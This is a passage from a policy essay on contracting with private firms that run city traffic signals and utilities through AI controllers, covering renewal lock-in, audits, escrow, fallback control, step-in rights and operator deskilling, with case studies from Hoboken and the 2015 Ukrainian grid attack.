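A city's alternatives depend less on how many firms sell AI than on how many could run its particular system next month. Many firms might bid for a first contract to run a city's signals, but the choice at renewal may be much narrower unless the city has kept its records and some of its engineers. Williamson made this point about cable franchises, and better models do not remove the problem. They do change how quickly a well-prepared city could bring in a new firm, since there is no road to rebuild and no large debt to refinance.

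A new operator could, in principle, receive the whole system in an afternoon, because software and data cost almost nothing to copy, whereas a highway comes with decades of wear and disputes over repairs. But a road company that loses its contract has to leave the road behind, while a software firm may be able to end a licence or shut down a server from another country. The city would then have no way to run its pumps unless it still had an older method that worked.

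## Contract terms for an AI operator

Suppose a city pays a firm $12 million a year for five years to run its 1,200 traffic signals with AI controllers. When the contract ends, an equally good rival offers the same price, but switching would cost the city $20 million for new connections, data work, retraining, and a period of running both systems. Spread over a five-year renewal, and ignoring interest, that is $4 million a year. The existing firm can therefore ask for up to $16 million a year before the city would save money by switching.

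The city can do most to reduce that sum before it signs, while several firms still want the contract. But protective clauses cost money too, because bidders charge for risk and some drop out. The city and its costs are invented. A real city could find out what a clause costs by asking each bidder to quote prices with and without it.

### Existing clauses for buying AI

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a voluntary set of terms that a public body can attach to a contract with an AI supplier. The EU's AI Act counts safety components in road traffic, water supply and electricity as high-risk, so the terms would probably suit an AI operator's controllers. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* adds a commentary and a lighter version for AI that is not high-risk. The clauses leave out payment, acceptance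 and liability, among other things, according to the law firm Cooley's *Model contractual clauses for AI procurement in the EU*.

The nearest American equivalent is the White House budget office's memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). It applies to federal agencies, but a city can copy its terms. In October 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government, introduced a standard clause for purchases of large language models.

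*Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) is about cities, but mainly covers software that scores streets or draws proposed designs. Mushkani's doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI* (2026), groups its procurement rules for such software under disclosure, audit and access, data, and updates and endings.

These texts mainly concern public bodies that buy an AI tool and use it themselves. M-25-22 does not cover AI that a contractor uses at its own option. The GSA clause also does not apply when the AI stays inside the contractor's own systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A contract that required AI control of signals would be harder to exempt, but a road company that automated its control room halfway through a concession could fall outside both. Any long infrastructure contract therefore needs its own clause requiring the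 operator to disclose AI controllers and get consent before putting them in charge.

### Term length and break points

Chicago's parking meter lease runs for 75 years and Ontario's toll road lease for 99, so they will constrain generations of politicians who had no part in signing them. An AI operator has much less money to recover than the firms that paid for those leases, so a five-year contract should be long enough.

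Suppose the firm spends $10 million on software, connections and training before it starts. It needs $2 million a year to recover that over a five-year contract and $1 million a year over a ten-year one, so the shorter contract adds about $1 million to the yearly fee.

The contract should also have break points, dates on which the city can leave without proving that the operator did anything wrong. If it leaves, the city should pay the set-up cost the operator has not yet recovered, on a schedule both sides agree to at the start. In the example, the payment would be $4 million after three years and nothing after five. It should exclude the operator's expected profit, which Italy's motorway contract included. Bidders will want a somewhat higher fee, since they could lose the profit on the later years.

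Tenders often run late, so the city also needs an option to extend the contract by a year or two at the original price. Without one, it could end up as dependent on the firm as the Post Office was on Fujitsu. Bidders will charge for the option, because the city is most likely to use it when the original price has fallen below the market rate.

The European Commission's clauses do not address contract length. Vought's memo recommends that agencies decide in advance what would make them stop using a system, such as higher costs or worse performance. It also encourages them to favour suppliers that do not use fixed contract lengths to concentrate spending with one firm. It does not set a maximum term or a price for leaving a contract.

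### Payment for measured service

Chicago spent much of the lump sum it received for its parking meters on short-term budget gaps. A city would normally pay an AI operator, but the operator could still offer a lump sum at signing in return for a higher fee. If it offered $50 million and recovered the money over 20 years at 9% interest, the fee would rise by about $5.5 million a year. If the city could borrow the same amount at 4%, it would pay about $3.7 million a year, and the loan would be separate from its traffic signal contract. With the operator's lump sum, the city would also have to repay the balance before it could change firms. The city should refuse the lump sum, even though it would then have to pay for the whole service from its yearly budget.

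Part of the fee should depend on results, which the city measures with its own detectors and compares with a year of readings from before the contract. The measures have to cover buses, pedestrians and emergency vehicles as well as cars, because a firm paid a bonus only for shorter car journeys could earn it by making pedestrians wait longer to cross.

Suppose $1.8 million of the $12 million depends on results. A bidder that expects to lose a third of that $1.8 million because of bad weather and growing suburbs will add about $600,000 to its price. The city can reduce this increase by adjusting the performance targets to account for traffic volume, or by comparing its streets with similar ones in neighbouring towns.

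Vought's memo strongly encourages payment by results and warns agencies to check that the measures match what they want. The European clauses have an annex for accuracy targets, but the public body has to fill it in. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells calls the article on accuracy "an empty shell" for this reason. He also objects that model clauses from the Society for Computers & Law often refer to "Good Industry Practice", since a supplier could agree to strict-sounding terms and then weaken them through the definition of that phrase. The city is safer with numerical limits, such as a maximum wait of 90 seconds at a pedestrian crossing.

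### Ordinary changes in policy

Chicago still pays for routine decisions through true-up payments, and the State Route 91 contract forbade some of them altogether.

An AI operator's contract should list the changes for which the city owes no compensation, including bus lanes, school crossings, speed limits, roadworks, street festivals and new housing. If a change makes a target unfair, the two sides adjust the target by a method set out in the contract. The city pays only for extra work, at listed prices. If the listed price for reconfiguring a junction were $8,000, a city that redesigned 40 junctions a year would pay $320,000.

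A clause like Indiana's would instead restore the operator's expected income. If a new bus lane cost the operator its bonus at 60 junctions, or 5% of the total, the city would owe it about $90,000 a year until the contract ended. That sum is small, but the claims would accumulate, and the city and the operator would have to argue separately about what caused each loss.

The operator still needs protection from a city that acts in bad faith, for example by setting impossible targets to avoid paying the bonus. The contract should therefore keep compensation for acts aimed at the operator and have an independent expert settle disputes.

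A signal operator would presumably want a higher fee for accepting weaker protection, much as toll road investors pay less for a concession on those terms. The increase should be modest, because the firm in the example receives 85% of its fee regardless of traffic. Some firms may still refuse if the list of changes is open-ended, which is a reason to specify the changes in the contract.

None of the AI texts deals with this problem. The European Commission's clauses stop a supplier from charging extra for work the clauses require, unless the parties agree otherwise, but they do not cover changes in a city's own plans. The list of excluded projects in Texas's State Highway 130 contract is a better model.

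### A new owner or a new model

Chicago had the right to approve a sale of its parking meter concession, and it used that right to obtain cash and a share of the meters' future profits. A city that relies on an AI operator has another reason to want this right, because the operator's buyer might discontinue the product or move every customer to its own.

The change-of-control clause should cover a sale of the parent company as well as the operator itself. It should list the grounds for refusing a buyer and give the city perhaps 90 days to decide once it has full information. Chicago risked arbitration costs if it missed its deadline. Our invented city could avoid that risk if the contract let it leave without paying the break price when it objects to the buyer.

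A city's veto over the sale of its AI operator mostly hurts young firms, whose founders and investors often hope to sell. The veto lowers the price they can expect, so it might drive away firms that would keep the market competitive. The city can limit the harm by promising to approve any buyer that meets published conditions, such as experience in a city of similar size.

A new underlying model could change the service more than a new shareholder would. Under the European clauses, the supplier must repeat its conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", but it carries out the assessment itself. The definition of that term excludes changes planned for in the initial assessment, so a supplier that had planned to replace its model every six months could argue that none of the replacements was a substantial modification.

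The GSA clause requires contractors to tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that makes the model's output markedly worse or weakens its safeguards (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Seven days is not long enough to test a signal controller. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post for private buyers, Zava praises the clause for combining notice, access to the successor model, and tests that the buyer runs. The city should ask for all three, with about 90 days' notice, and for the right to refuse a model that fails its tests.

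An operator that rents its model from a large AI company can promise this only if that company makes the same promise. Otherwise the operator has to charge more to cover the risk, or use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep running. The clause therefore favours bidders that host their own models, and some firms that rent better models may not bid.

### Testing and undoing updates

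Hart and colleagues warned that a private operator may cut quality in ways the contract does not mention. With an AI operator, a software update can make such a cut overnight without anyone at the city knowing.

The city can require the firm to introduce each update in stages. The new version might run for two weeks without controlling anything, then control 24 signals, then 240, and finally all 1,200. The firm keeps the previous version ready and returns to it within a set time if a measure falls below its limit. Urgent security fixes can skip the stages, as long as the firm reports them the same day.

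Vought's memo requires agencies to use their own test data for independent evaluations and says the vendor should not have access to that data. It also encourages contracts that make vendors meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or go back to the old one if the new one fails. The Society for Computers & Law's clauses, as Sanchez-Graells describes them, likewise contain a duty to roll back a malfunctioning system. The European clauses let the public body audit the system after a substantial modification, but do not include a right to the earlier version.

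For traffic signals, the city could hold back its records of a snowstorm, a blackout and the night a stadium emptied during a train strike. Replaying those records would show whether the new version sends unsafe commands or freezes. It would show much less about journey times, because the records reflect how drivers responded to the old timings. The city needs a traffic simulator to estimate journey times, and because simulators have errors, the trial on 24 real signals is still necessary.

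If an update would save drivers $100,000 a month, a month of staged testing costs them $100,000. The city might also need two engineers and a simulator, at perhaps $500,000 a year. The bigger problem for bidders may be having to keep an old version running for one customer. Firms that run a single version for everyone may charge a lot for this or decline to bid.

### Operating data and open interfaces

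In the example, the existing firm's advantage at renewal consists mostly of connections and records. The table breaks down the $20 million cost of changing firms and shows how much of it the city could avoid by paying for preparation in the first contract.

| Millions of dollars | No preparation | Data transfer paid for | Open interfaces paid for too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting new software to the signals | 8 | 8 | 3 |
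| Collecting and cleaning the records | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Running both systems side by side | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Retraining staff | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Cost of changing firms** | **20** | **15** | **10** |
| Most the existing firm can add per year | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Highest renewal fee per year | 16 | 15 | 14 |

Under a data transfer clause, the firm sends the city a usable copy of every sensor reading, command, timing plan and correction, every day, in a format the city chooses. Suppose the city pays $3 million for this at signature and then saves up to $1 million a year in years six to ten. At 5% interest, those savings are worth about $3.4 million at signature, so the city comes out slightly ahead if the firm would otherwise have charged the full $4 million extra. If the firm would have charged only half of that, the savings are worth $1.7 million, and the clause does not pay for itself by the end of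 the first renewal.

Waiting until year five to buy the records would cost more. Only the existing firm could supply them, and doing so would reduce what it could charge at renewal by $5 million. It would have no reason to accept less than $5 million for work that costs $3 million. At signature, the firms are still competing, so each has to quote a price close to its cost.

Open interfaces work in a similar way. The city owns the software layer that links the controllers to the signals and detectors, and publishes how it works so that a new firm can connect to it.

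Williamson accepted that firms expecting a captive customer may bid less for the first contract, so a city that makes leaving easy should expect higher first bids. In the extreme case, bidders would count on collecting the whole $20 million at renewal and discount the first contract by that amount, charging $8 million a year for five years and $16 million a year for the next five. The city would pay $120 million over ten years, the same as at a steady $12 million a year, but the council that signed the first contract would look thrifty and a later one would have to pay the higher price. The winner might also be the firm most confident of its power to overcharge, much as the better-connected builder wins in Engel's model of renegotiation.

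The existing texts are strongest on data. In the European Commission's clauses, the public body owns the data it provides and the data the supplier creates or collects under the contract, including cleaned and labelled versions. The supplier must hand this data over on request in a common file format. It must also hand over data it brought with it, unless the contract exempts that data. An operator could still delay a handover at an awkward moment, so a daily copy is safer.

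Vought's memo goes further on software, listing rights to code and models produced under the contract as a protection against lock-in and encouraging agencies to favour products with well-defined interfaces. It also requires a permanent ban on using the agency's non-public data to train commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. Data from 1,200 signals could help the firm win work elsewhere, so a city might consent in exchange for a lower fee, provided that any successor receives the same data.

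### Logs and audits

Chicago got daily data on its parking meters only after a dispute, and the Post Office had to ask Fujitsu for records from the Horizon accounting system. An AI operator should give the city a full log from the first day.

For each signal, the log should record the detector readings, the software version, the commands the software issued, and any human override. The firm should write the log directly to storage that the city controls. One record per signal per second comes to about 104 million records a day. At 200 bytes each, a year of records would take up about 7.6 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive.

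An auditor cannot tell from a log alone why a learned system chose a particular green time. But if the firm also keeps each version of the model, the auditor can rerun it with the same inputs, or change one input, and compare the outputs. This could help settle a dispute about whether a bus lane or a software update caused longer queues.

The European Commission's clauses require automatic logs and make the supplier hand them over when the contract ends, but real-time access is optional. It should be compulsory for an AI operator, because the operator runs the system and the city would otherwise see only what the operator showed it.

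The same clauses allow an audit once a year and after any substantial modification. The public body may use an independent auditor and publish the conclusions. A supplier that does not fix the problems in time is in default. The public body pays the auditor and pays the supplier a reasonable fee for helping, but it owes the supplier nothing if the audit finds a breach. An AI operator's contract should add an audit after every serious incident and let the public body audit subcontractors, including the model's supplier.

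Firms worry about trade secrets. Industry strongly resisted GSA's first draft of its AI contract clause, issued in March 2026, and the June version exempted trade secrets from the documentation contractors must provide, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). As a compromise, a city could let an independent auditor see everything, under a duty of confidence, and publish only the findings.

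### Liability

A city can end up bearing an AI operator's losses, as the public did with Metronet, if it signs with a small subsidiary that can't pay for damage. The city should ask for insurance and a guarantee from the parent company.

The contract should treat every action of the controllers as an action of the firm. Otherwise the firm could argue that it had taken reasonable care and that nobody could have predicted what the software did. In the example, the city might limit the firm's liability to $24 million (two years' fees) per incident, with no limit for deliberate breaches. If there is a 1% chance each year of an incident costing the full amount, the expected cost is $240,000 a year, and an insurer will charge more than that. Small firms may be unable to get the guarantee or the insurance at any price, so a high limit reduces the number of bidders.

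If a firm's insurance paid at most $100 million per incident, and a bad update caused damage in all 40 cities the firm served, an equal split would give each city only $2.5 million. The city should therefore require the firm to hold a policy with an amount reserved for that city alone.

The European Commission's clauses make the supplier cover third-party claims over intellectual property and data protection, but not over crashes or flooded streets. Will reports that the GSA clause caps a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order. If our city had adopted that cap and placed one-year orders of $12 million, it could recover at most $3 million towards the $20 million cost of changing firms. A single five-year order would raise the maximum to $15 million.

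### Rehearsing the exit

Puerto Rico won the right in court to replace its grid operator and only then had to work out how to do it. A city can find out before signing how hard it would be to replace a signal operator. It can ask the preferred bidder to set up its controllers on 30 signals in one district and then hand them over to a second team, which has to take charge using only the documents, data and staff time that the exit plan promises.

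The runner-up in the tender could supply that team, since it has an incentive to point out what is missing. It might discover, for instance, that nobody had written down how the winning firm corrects for broken detectors. The city would add that information to the exit plan before signing, while the firm still wanted the contract.

The system is new and simple at this stage. After a few years, the controllers will depend on many local adjustments that the first rehearsal could not have covered, so the city should repeat it in a different district each year.

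The exit plan should fix the price of the firm's help and let its employees take jobs with the successor. The firm should have to keep running the signals for up to a year after the contract ends, at the old price. It should not be allowed to delay the transition until the city sets money aside, as LUMA reportedly can, or to stop work during a dispute. Under the European clauses, a dispute over the supplier's audit fee never justifies suspending the work, and a city could extend that rule to every dispute.

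A rehearsal might take three months and cost $500,000, including payment for the second team. The preferred bidder would also have to show a competitor how it works, and some firms will refuse. The city could use its own engineers instead, but they may be less likely to notice gaps.

Vought's memo tells agencies to look for signs of lock-in during product demonstrations. It also asks them to agree with the vendor on a data transfer plan as soon as they decide not to extend a contract. By then, the vendor is losing the customer and has little to gain from helping. An optional provision in the European Commission's clauses requires the supplier to explain how to maintain the risk management system if the public body keeps using the AI after the contract ends.

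### Publishing the contract before the vote

Chicago's council had two days to study its meter lease, while Indiana's legislature had seven weeks for its toll road. For the signals, the city should publish the full text at least 60 days before the vote, along with:

- the price of leaving at each break point
- the results of the exit rehearsal
- an independent estimate of what it would cost the city to run the signals itself

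The firm can ask to black out security details and real trade secrets, but it should have to justify each request. The same rule should apply to later amendments and extensions, like the letter that led to LUMA losing its contract.

Publication takes the city some time, and bidders have to hold their prices open for two more months. Competitors also learn what the winner charges. That might deter a firm that charges each city a different price, but it would help the next city to buy.

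One vote may be enough for a road, which changes slowly. For AI systems, Mushkani proposes that the city separately authorise design, purchase, a pilot, wider use and renewal. Each decision requires certain documents, and events such as a cluster of complaints or use beyond the approved purpose should trigger a pause. For signals, the council could first approve software that advises human operators, then vote again before the software acts alone. Bidders would then have to price a contract that might stop at the pilot.

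The European clauses allow a public body to share technical documentation and publish audit conclusions, but do not require it to publish the contract before buying.

### What only concession practice supplies

| Clause | European Commission | Vought | Concession contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term and price of leaving | No | Criteria for ending use | Yes |
| Payment by results | Blank form for accuracy targets | Encouraged | Yes |
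| No compensation for ordinary policy | No | No | In some, such as Texas's |
| Approval of a new owner | No | No | In some, such as Chicago's |
| Control over a new model | Supplier repeats its assessment | Notice suggested | No |
| Testing and rollback | Tests and audits, no rollback | Yes | No |
| Data and open interfaces | Data only | Yes | Mostly physical handback |
| Logs and audits | Yes | Testing and monitoring | Inspections and accounts |
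| Liability for physical damage | No | No | Yes |
| Exit plan | Handover of data and logs | Transfer plan at the end | Handback terms, seldom a rehearsal |
| Publication before the vote | No | No | Depends on the government |

The clauses on money and ownership come mainly from concessions, and those on models and data mainly from the AI texts. Mushkani's four groups of procurement rules understandably do not have an obvious place for compensation or a change of owner, since a city that buys mapping software does not expect the supplier to claim lost income when the city builds a bus lane.

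A city may lack the bargaining power to get all of these clauses. Even GSA, buying for the federal government, had to compromise. By June 2026 it had added a limit on decommissioning costs and a chance for contractors to fix a breach before termination. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia then objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to rules on "unbiased" output, among other things (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Will reports that the final version softened those rules but kept the government's right to run its own tests and strengthened its right to suspend the model. Suppliers may therefore concede testing terms more easily than liability terms, although this is only one negotiation.

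Several cities could agree on one set of clauses and buy together, so a firm that refused the terms would lose all of them as customers. But joint buying would expose more cities to the same bad update.

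## Step-in rights when the controller is an AI

A step-in right lets a city take control at once, for example when the firm running its signals goes bankrupt or its controllers start giving dangerous commands, whereas an exit plan gives the city months to prepare for a new operator. Concession contracts already cover when an authority may step in and who pays. An authority that takes over a road can hire a contractor with trucks and snowploughs. With an AI operator, the firm may hold nearly everything the authority would need to run the system.

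Hoboken, New Jersey, had this problem in 2006 with an automated garage it owned, which used lifts and pallets to park about 300 cars. Robotic Parking, a Florida firm, had developed the software and ran the garage. According to the magazine Government Technology, the software licence had ended in 2005, and the city was renting the software by the month when the firm asked to raise the rent from $23,250 to $27,900. Days before the contract expired, a city official and several police officers escorted the firm's staff out. The staff took the manuals with them, and the garage stopped with customers' cars inside and no practical way to get them out by hand.

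Route Fifty (2006) reported that city officials said the firm had put a "time bomb" in the code, while the firm said the city was trying to use its software without a licence. The two sides reached a tentative agreement in federal court eight days after the eviction, according to *City of Hoboken New Jersey and Robotic Parking Systems, Inc*. Hoboken agreed to pay Robotic Parking $5,500 a month for the software and a rival firm, Unitronics, $23,250 a month to run the garage. Together, these payments were $850 a month more than the fee the city had refused. The city then paid $1.9 million for a new system, according to CNNMoney.

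To use a step-in right against an AI operator, an authority needs:

- fallback control, a simpler means of running the system, by people or by fixed rules, when the AI controller is off
- staff who have practised using it
- its own passwords, keys and network connections
- up-to-date records of the network
- a licence to use the operator's software that survives a default
- escrow, the deposit of software, data or model files with a third party, who releases them on agreed events

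Hoboken owned the building and the machinery but had almost nothing on this list.

### Fallback control by fixed rules

Each signalled junction has a roadside cabinet with a small computer that can store fixed timing plans and choose between them by the time of day. According to FHWA, most traffic engineers consider four plans the minimum, for the morning peak, daytime, evening peak and night.

A traffic-signal cabinet can switch to its stored timing plans on its own, even if the city's central computers are down. The AI controller sends it a regular "heartbeat" message along with the commands. If no heartbeat arrives for 60 seconds, or a command would make pedestrians wait longer than the agreed limit, the cabinet ignores the AI and loads the stored plan for that hour. For a water tank, the fallback might be a float switch that starts a pump when the level drops to two metres and stops it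 at four.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries, recommends that infrastructure owners make sure any process using AI can return to traditional automation or manual operation. Montana's legislature considered requiring a way to return to human control but dropped the rule.

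An AI controller may mask the fault that should trigger the authority to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automatic control can compensate for a failing part until the problem is beyond control. If a water pump is wearing out, the controller might run the others harder and keep the pressure normal until no spare capacity is left. The authority's alarms should therefore track how hard the equipment is working as well as the pressure at the tap.

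Fallback control usually performs worse than the AI. The developers of Pittsburgh's AI traffic signals measured a 25% cut in travel time. At that rate, a 20-minute journey takes 15 minutes with the AI, and switching it off adds five minutes. The delay will be longer if the stored signal plans are old, because the city will have grown and drivers will have moved to the streets that the AI made faster.

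Suppose the city with 1,200 signals has let its plans go out of date and needs 20 hours to retime each signal. The 24,000 hours of work would take twelve engineers 15 months if each worked 1,600 hours a year and did nothing else. During a takeover, they would also have to run the system. Keeping two people at a control desk day and night takes 17,520 of the team's 19,200 hours a year. The remaining hours would be enough to retime 84 signals a year, so the whole job would take about 14 years.

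The city therefore has to keep the plans current even though nobody is using them. FHWA recommends reviewing signal timings every three to five years, or more often if traffic changes significantly. If every review led to a retiming, the city would retime 240 to 400 signals a year, which is work for three to five engineers.

The AI operator could do most of this more cheaply. Its detectors already collect much of the traffic data, and a separate count costs $500 to $1,000 or more per junction, by FHWA's fairly old estimate. If the contract required the operator to draft new fixed plans every year, and a city engineer spent two hours checking each junction, the checks would take 2,400 hours a year, or the time of one and a half engineers. But the operator has a reason to draft poor plans, since a bad fallback makes its service look better and makes it harder for the city to leave. The city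 should try the plans on the street before it accepts them.

Keeping the plans current won't help if the city relies on the AI instead of physical capacity. A city that builds fewer sewers because software makes better use of the existing ones will have more overflows when the software is off, however well it trains its staff. South Bend may now be in this position, since the federal government cut its required spending on sewers after the city installed automated gates.

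### Closing breakers by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut off about 225,000 customers. They had spent months inside the companies' networks and stolen staff passwords. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes control-room staff watching cursors move across their screens as the attackers opened breakers at dozens of substations. The attackers had changed the passwords, so the staff could not log back in.

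The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They wiped computers, disabled the devices that connected substations to the control rooms, and cut the backup power at one control centre. They flooded a call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not report the outage.

The companies sent crews to the substations, where they switched the equipment from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. Service returned within three to six hours, according to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. One of the companies lost 30 substations at about 3:30 p.m. and had reconnected all 80,000 affected customers by 6:56 p.m.

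The companies then had to operate without their usual controls. Sobczak and Behr report that the worst hit spent months in manual mode because they could not trust their networks. Two months after the attack, they were still working under "constrained operations", according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*.

That account comes from interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations, and the American investigators did not examine the technical evidence themselves. In *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), SANS and E-ISAC, the information-sharing centre for North America's electricity industry, also drew on samples of the malicious software and considered the attack confirmed.

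Ukraine's recovery shows that manual control can work, but conditions were favourable. The weather was unusually mild, the outage affected a small share of the country's customers, and the companies still had crews who knew how to work the breakers. SANS warned that utilities that rely more on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems manually.

The task was also simple. A breaker stays closed until something opens it, so each one needed a single action. According to the SANS article, many utilities have lost their control systems without losing power, because the equipment stayed as it was. Many AI controllers make a new decision every few minutes, so a crew taking over from one would have to keep making decisions too. Stored plans can do this for traffic signals, but a power grid would need a full control room.

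### Passwords, keys and maps

Hoboken's IT officer said that the codes for several dozen components had changed overnight. An authority can avoid being locked out if it holds the administrator accounts itself and gives the operator access through them. It can then step in by withdrawing that access, without having to ask for a password. It should also own the communications network and have keys to every cabinet and pump house.

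After the attack in Ukraine, CISA advised companies to control remote access themselves, limit how long it lasts, and use procedures similar to those for locking out a machine during repair. It also advised against permanent remote connections for suppliers. An AI operator that runs its controllers from another city needs such a connection, so the authority should at least be able to cut it with a physical switch, because software might fail to carry out the command or leave queued actions running. SANS and E-ISAC also describe control software that limits each workstation to one area, so that an intruder using the eastern workstation cannot open breakers in the west. An authority could limit each of the operator's accounts in the same way.

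The authority also needs to know the current state of the network. FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* lists keeping a database of each signal's design, timings and past updates as a signal maintenance task. The daily copy of the operator's data should include any faults the AI has learned to work around as well, such as a detector that counts parked cars or a valve that sticks. The controller may be compensating for hundreds of such faults that nobody at the city knows about.

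### A licence that survives default

Without a licence, an authority that has stepped in may infringe the operator's copyright every time it runs the software. Robotic Parking complained that Hoboken had brought in a competitor and let it use Robotic Parking's software without paying. Bill Coats, an intellectual property lawyer who spoke to Government Technology about the case, recommended "carry-over" rights, which let a customer keep using the software while it looks for another supplier.

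For an AI operator, the licence should:

- continue through any step-in and for a year after the contract ends, whoever was at fault
- cover contractors working for the authority, including the operator's competitors
- prohibit any code that lets the firm disable the system remotely, and any need to contact the firm's servers for permission to run
- set the price in advance

If the city wrongly terminated the contract and kept the software without paying, the firm would be right to object. During a dispute, the city could pay the agreed fee into an account that neither side controls, and an arbitrator could decide who gets the money.

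If a bankrupt supplier cancels the contract, American law generally lets the customer keep using the licensed software as long as it keeps paying for the licence. But the supplier no longer has to maintain the software, so the authority needs the files and somebody who can work on them.

### What escrow can and cannot do

With ordinary software, the supplier gives an independent agent the source code and instructions for building a working copy. If the supplier goes out of business or stops supporting the product, the agent releases the code to the customer.

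An AI controller needs a larger deposit that includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the software that runs the model, the settings for each junction or pump, the test results and the installation instructions. The operator should deposit each version before it goes live, since a two-year-old model may not match the current network.

Even a complete deposit has three limits. First, the escrow agent may not release it quickly, because escrow agreements commonly let the supplier object, and the agent then waits for a ruling. Second, if the city stepped in because the controller was behaving dangerously, escrow would provide another copy of the same controller. The previous version might be safer, so the deposit should include that too. Third, somebody has to install the model, connect it to live data and run it.

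| Where the controller runs | What escrow can provide | What the authority still needs |
|---|---|---|
| On the authority's own computers | A complete working copy | An engineer who knows the system |
| On the operator's servers | The model, software and settings | Computers, live data connections and engineers |
| On a model rented from another AI company | The operator's own software and settings | The model itself, or a substitute |

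The computing power needed depends on the type of model. A small network trained to time traffic signals might have 10 million weights, which take up about 40 megabytes and run on an ordinary computer. A large language model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte even at one byte each, and running it requires specialised and expensive machines. An operator that rents its model can't deposit the weights, because it doesn't have them.

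CISA's AI guidance tells infrastructure owners to ask whether a supplier's system can run on site or without constant access to the supplier's cloud. If it can't, the authority could own the cloud account and let the operator manage it. The servers would then keep running after the operator lost access. The authority would still need engineers, so the contract should let it either hire the operator's staff, as Britain did when it took over rail franchises, or keep another firm on call.

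The companies that supply the operator's model and servers could also sign a direct agreement with the authority, much as lenders do in a concession. The agreement would require them to warn the authority before cutting off an operator that had not paid, and to accept payment from the authority instead. A large AI company may refuse to do this for one city, in which case the authority should assume that the AI will be unavailable after a takeover and plan to use the fallback until it finds a replacement.

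All this makes escrow most useful after a bankruptcy or a commercial dispute, once fallback control has kept the service going for the first few weeks. There is very little public experience of recovering an AI controller from escrow, so an authority should test the deposit before relying on it. Once a year, a team that does not work for the operator could build the controller from the deposited files, run it on a day's recorded traffic, and compare its commands with the live controller's.

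### Do people keep the skill?

Bainbridge's 1983 article explains why the people on standby may not be ready to take over. An experienced operator of an industrial process can move it smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent months watching a screen may have become a beginner again. The system usually needs a person when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill to handle than routine operation.

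Operators also need time to understand what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic system has to act without that knowledge. Watching closely all day doesn't solve this, because even motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour.

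The first people to supervise an automated system may do it well because they used to do the work themselves, but their successors will not have that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

The article's argument is based on earlier research on process plants and aircraft. More direct evidence has since come from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. The study covered only examinations done without the AI, in the three months before it arrived and the three months after.

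The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the AI arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they had not assigned examinations at random, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of it.

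In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial found no lasting loss in how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
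|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI had gone differed significantly from its rate before. However, the trial's confidence intervals allow for a fall of about five percentage points in either group, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The less experienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss.

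Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once people have to work without AI again. That is encouraging for the second month of a takeover, but on the first day the staff would be more like the Polish doctors, having relied on the AI until the day before.

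Neither study can show how much skill control-room staff would lose. The doctors still handled the instrument in every examination, while an AI operator's staff might go months without setting a pump. But staff with a good set of fixed rules would have easier decisions to make than doctors looking for a small growth on a moving image.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. Each shift at a water utility could run one pumping station manually for an hour, and the signal engineers could run one district on fixed plans every month. CISA's guidance adds that staff should learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound and feel of a machine. Some workers may welcome the practice, as Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present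 at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual.

### A takeover in four stages

The city could set out the following plan in the contract:

| Stage | Likely length | What the city does |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Seconds to an hour | Decides that the AI must stop controlling the signals |
| Switch to fallback | Minutes to hours | Blocks the operator's commands, loads the stored plans and visits cabinets that did not switch |
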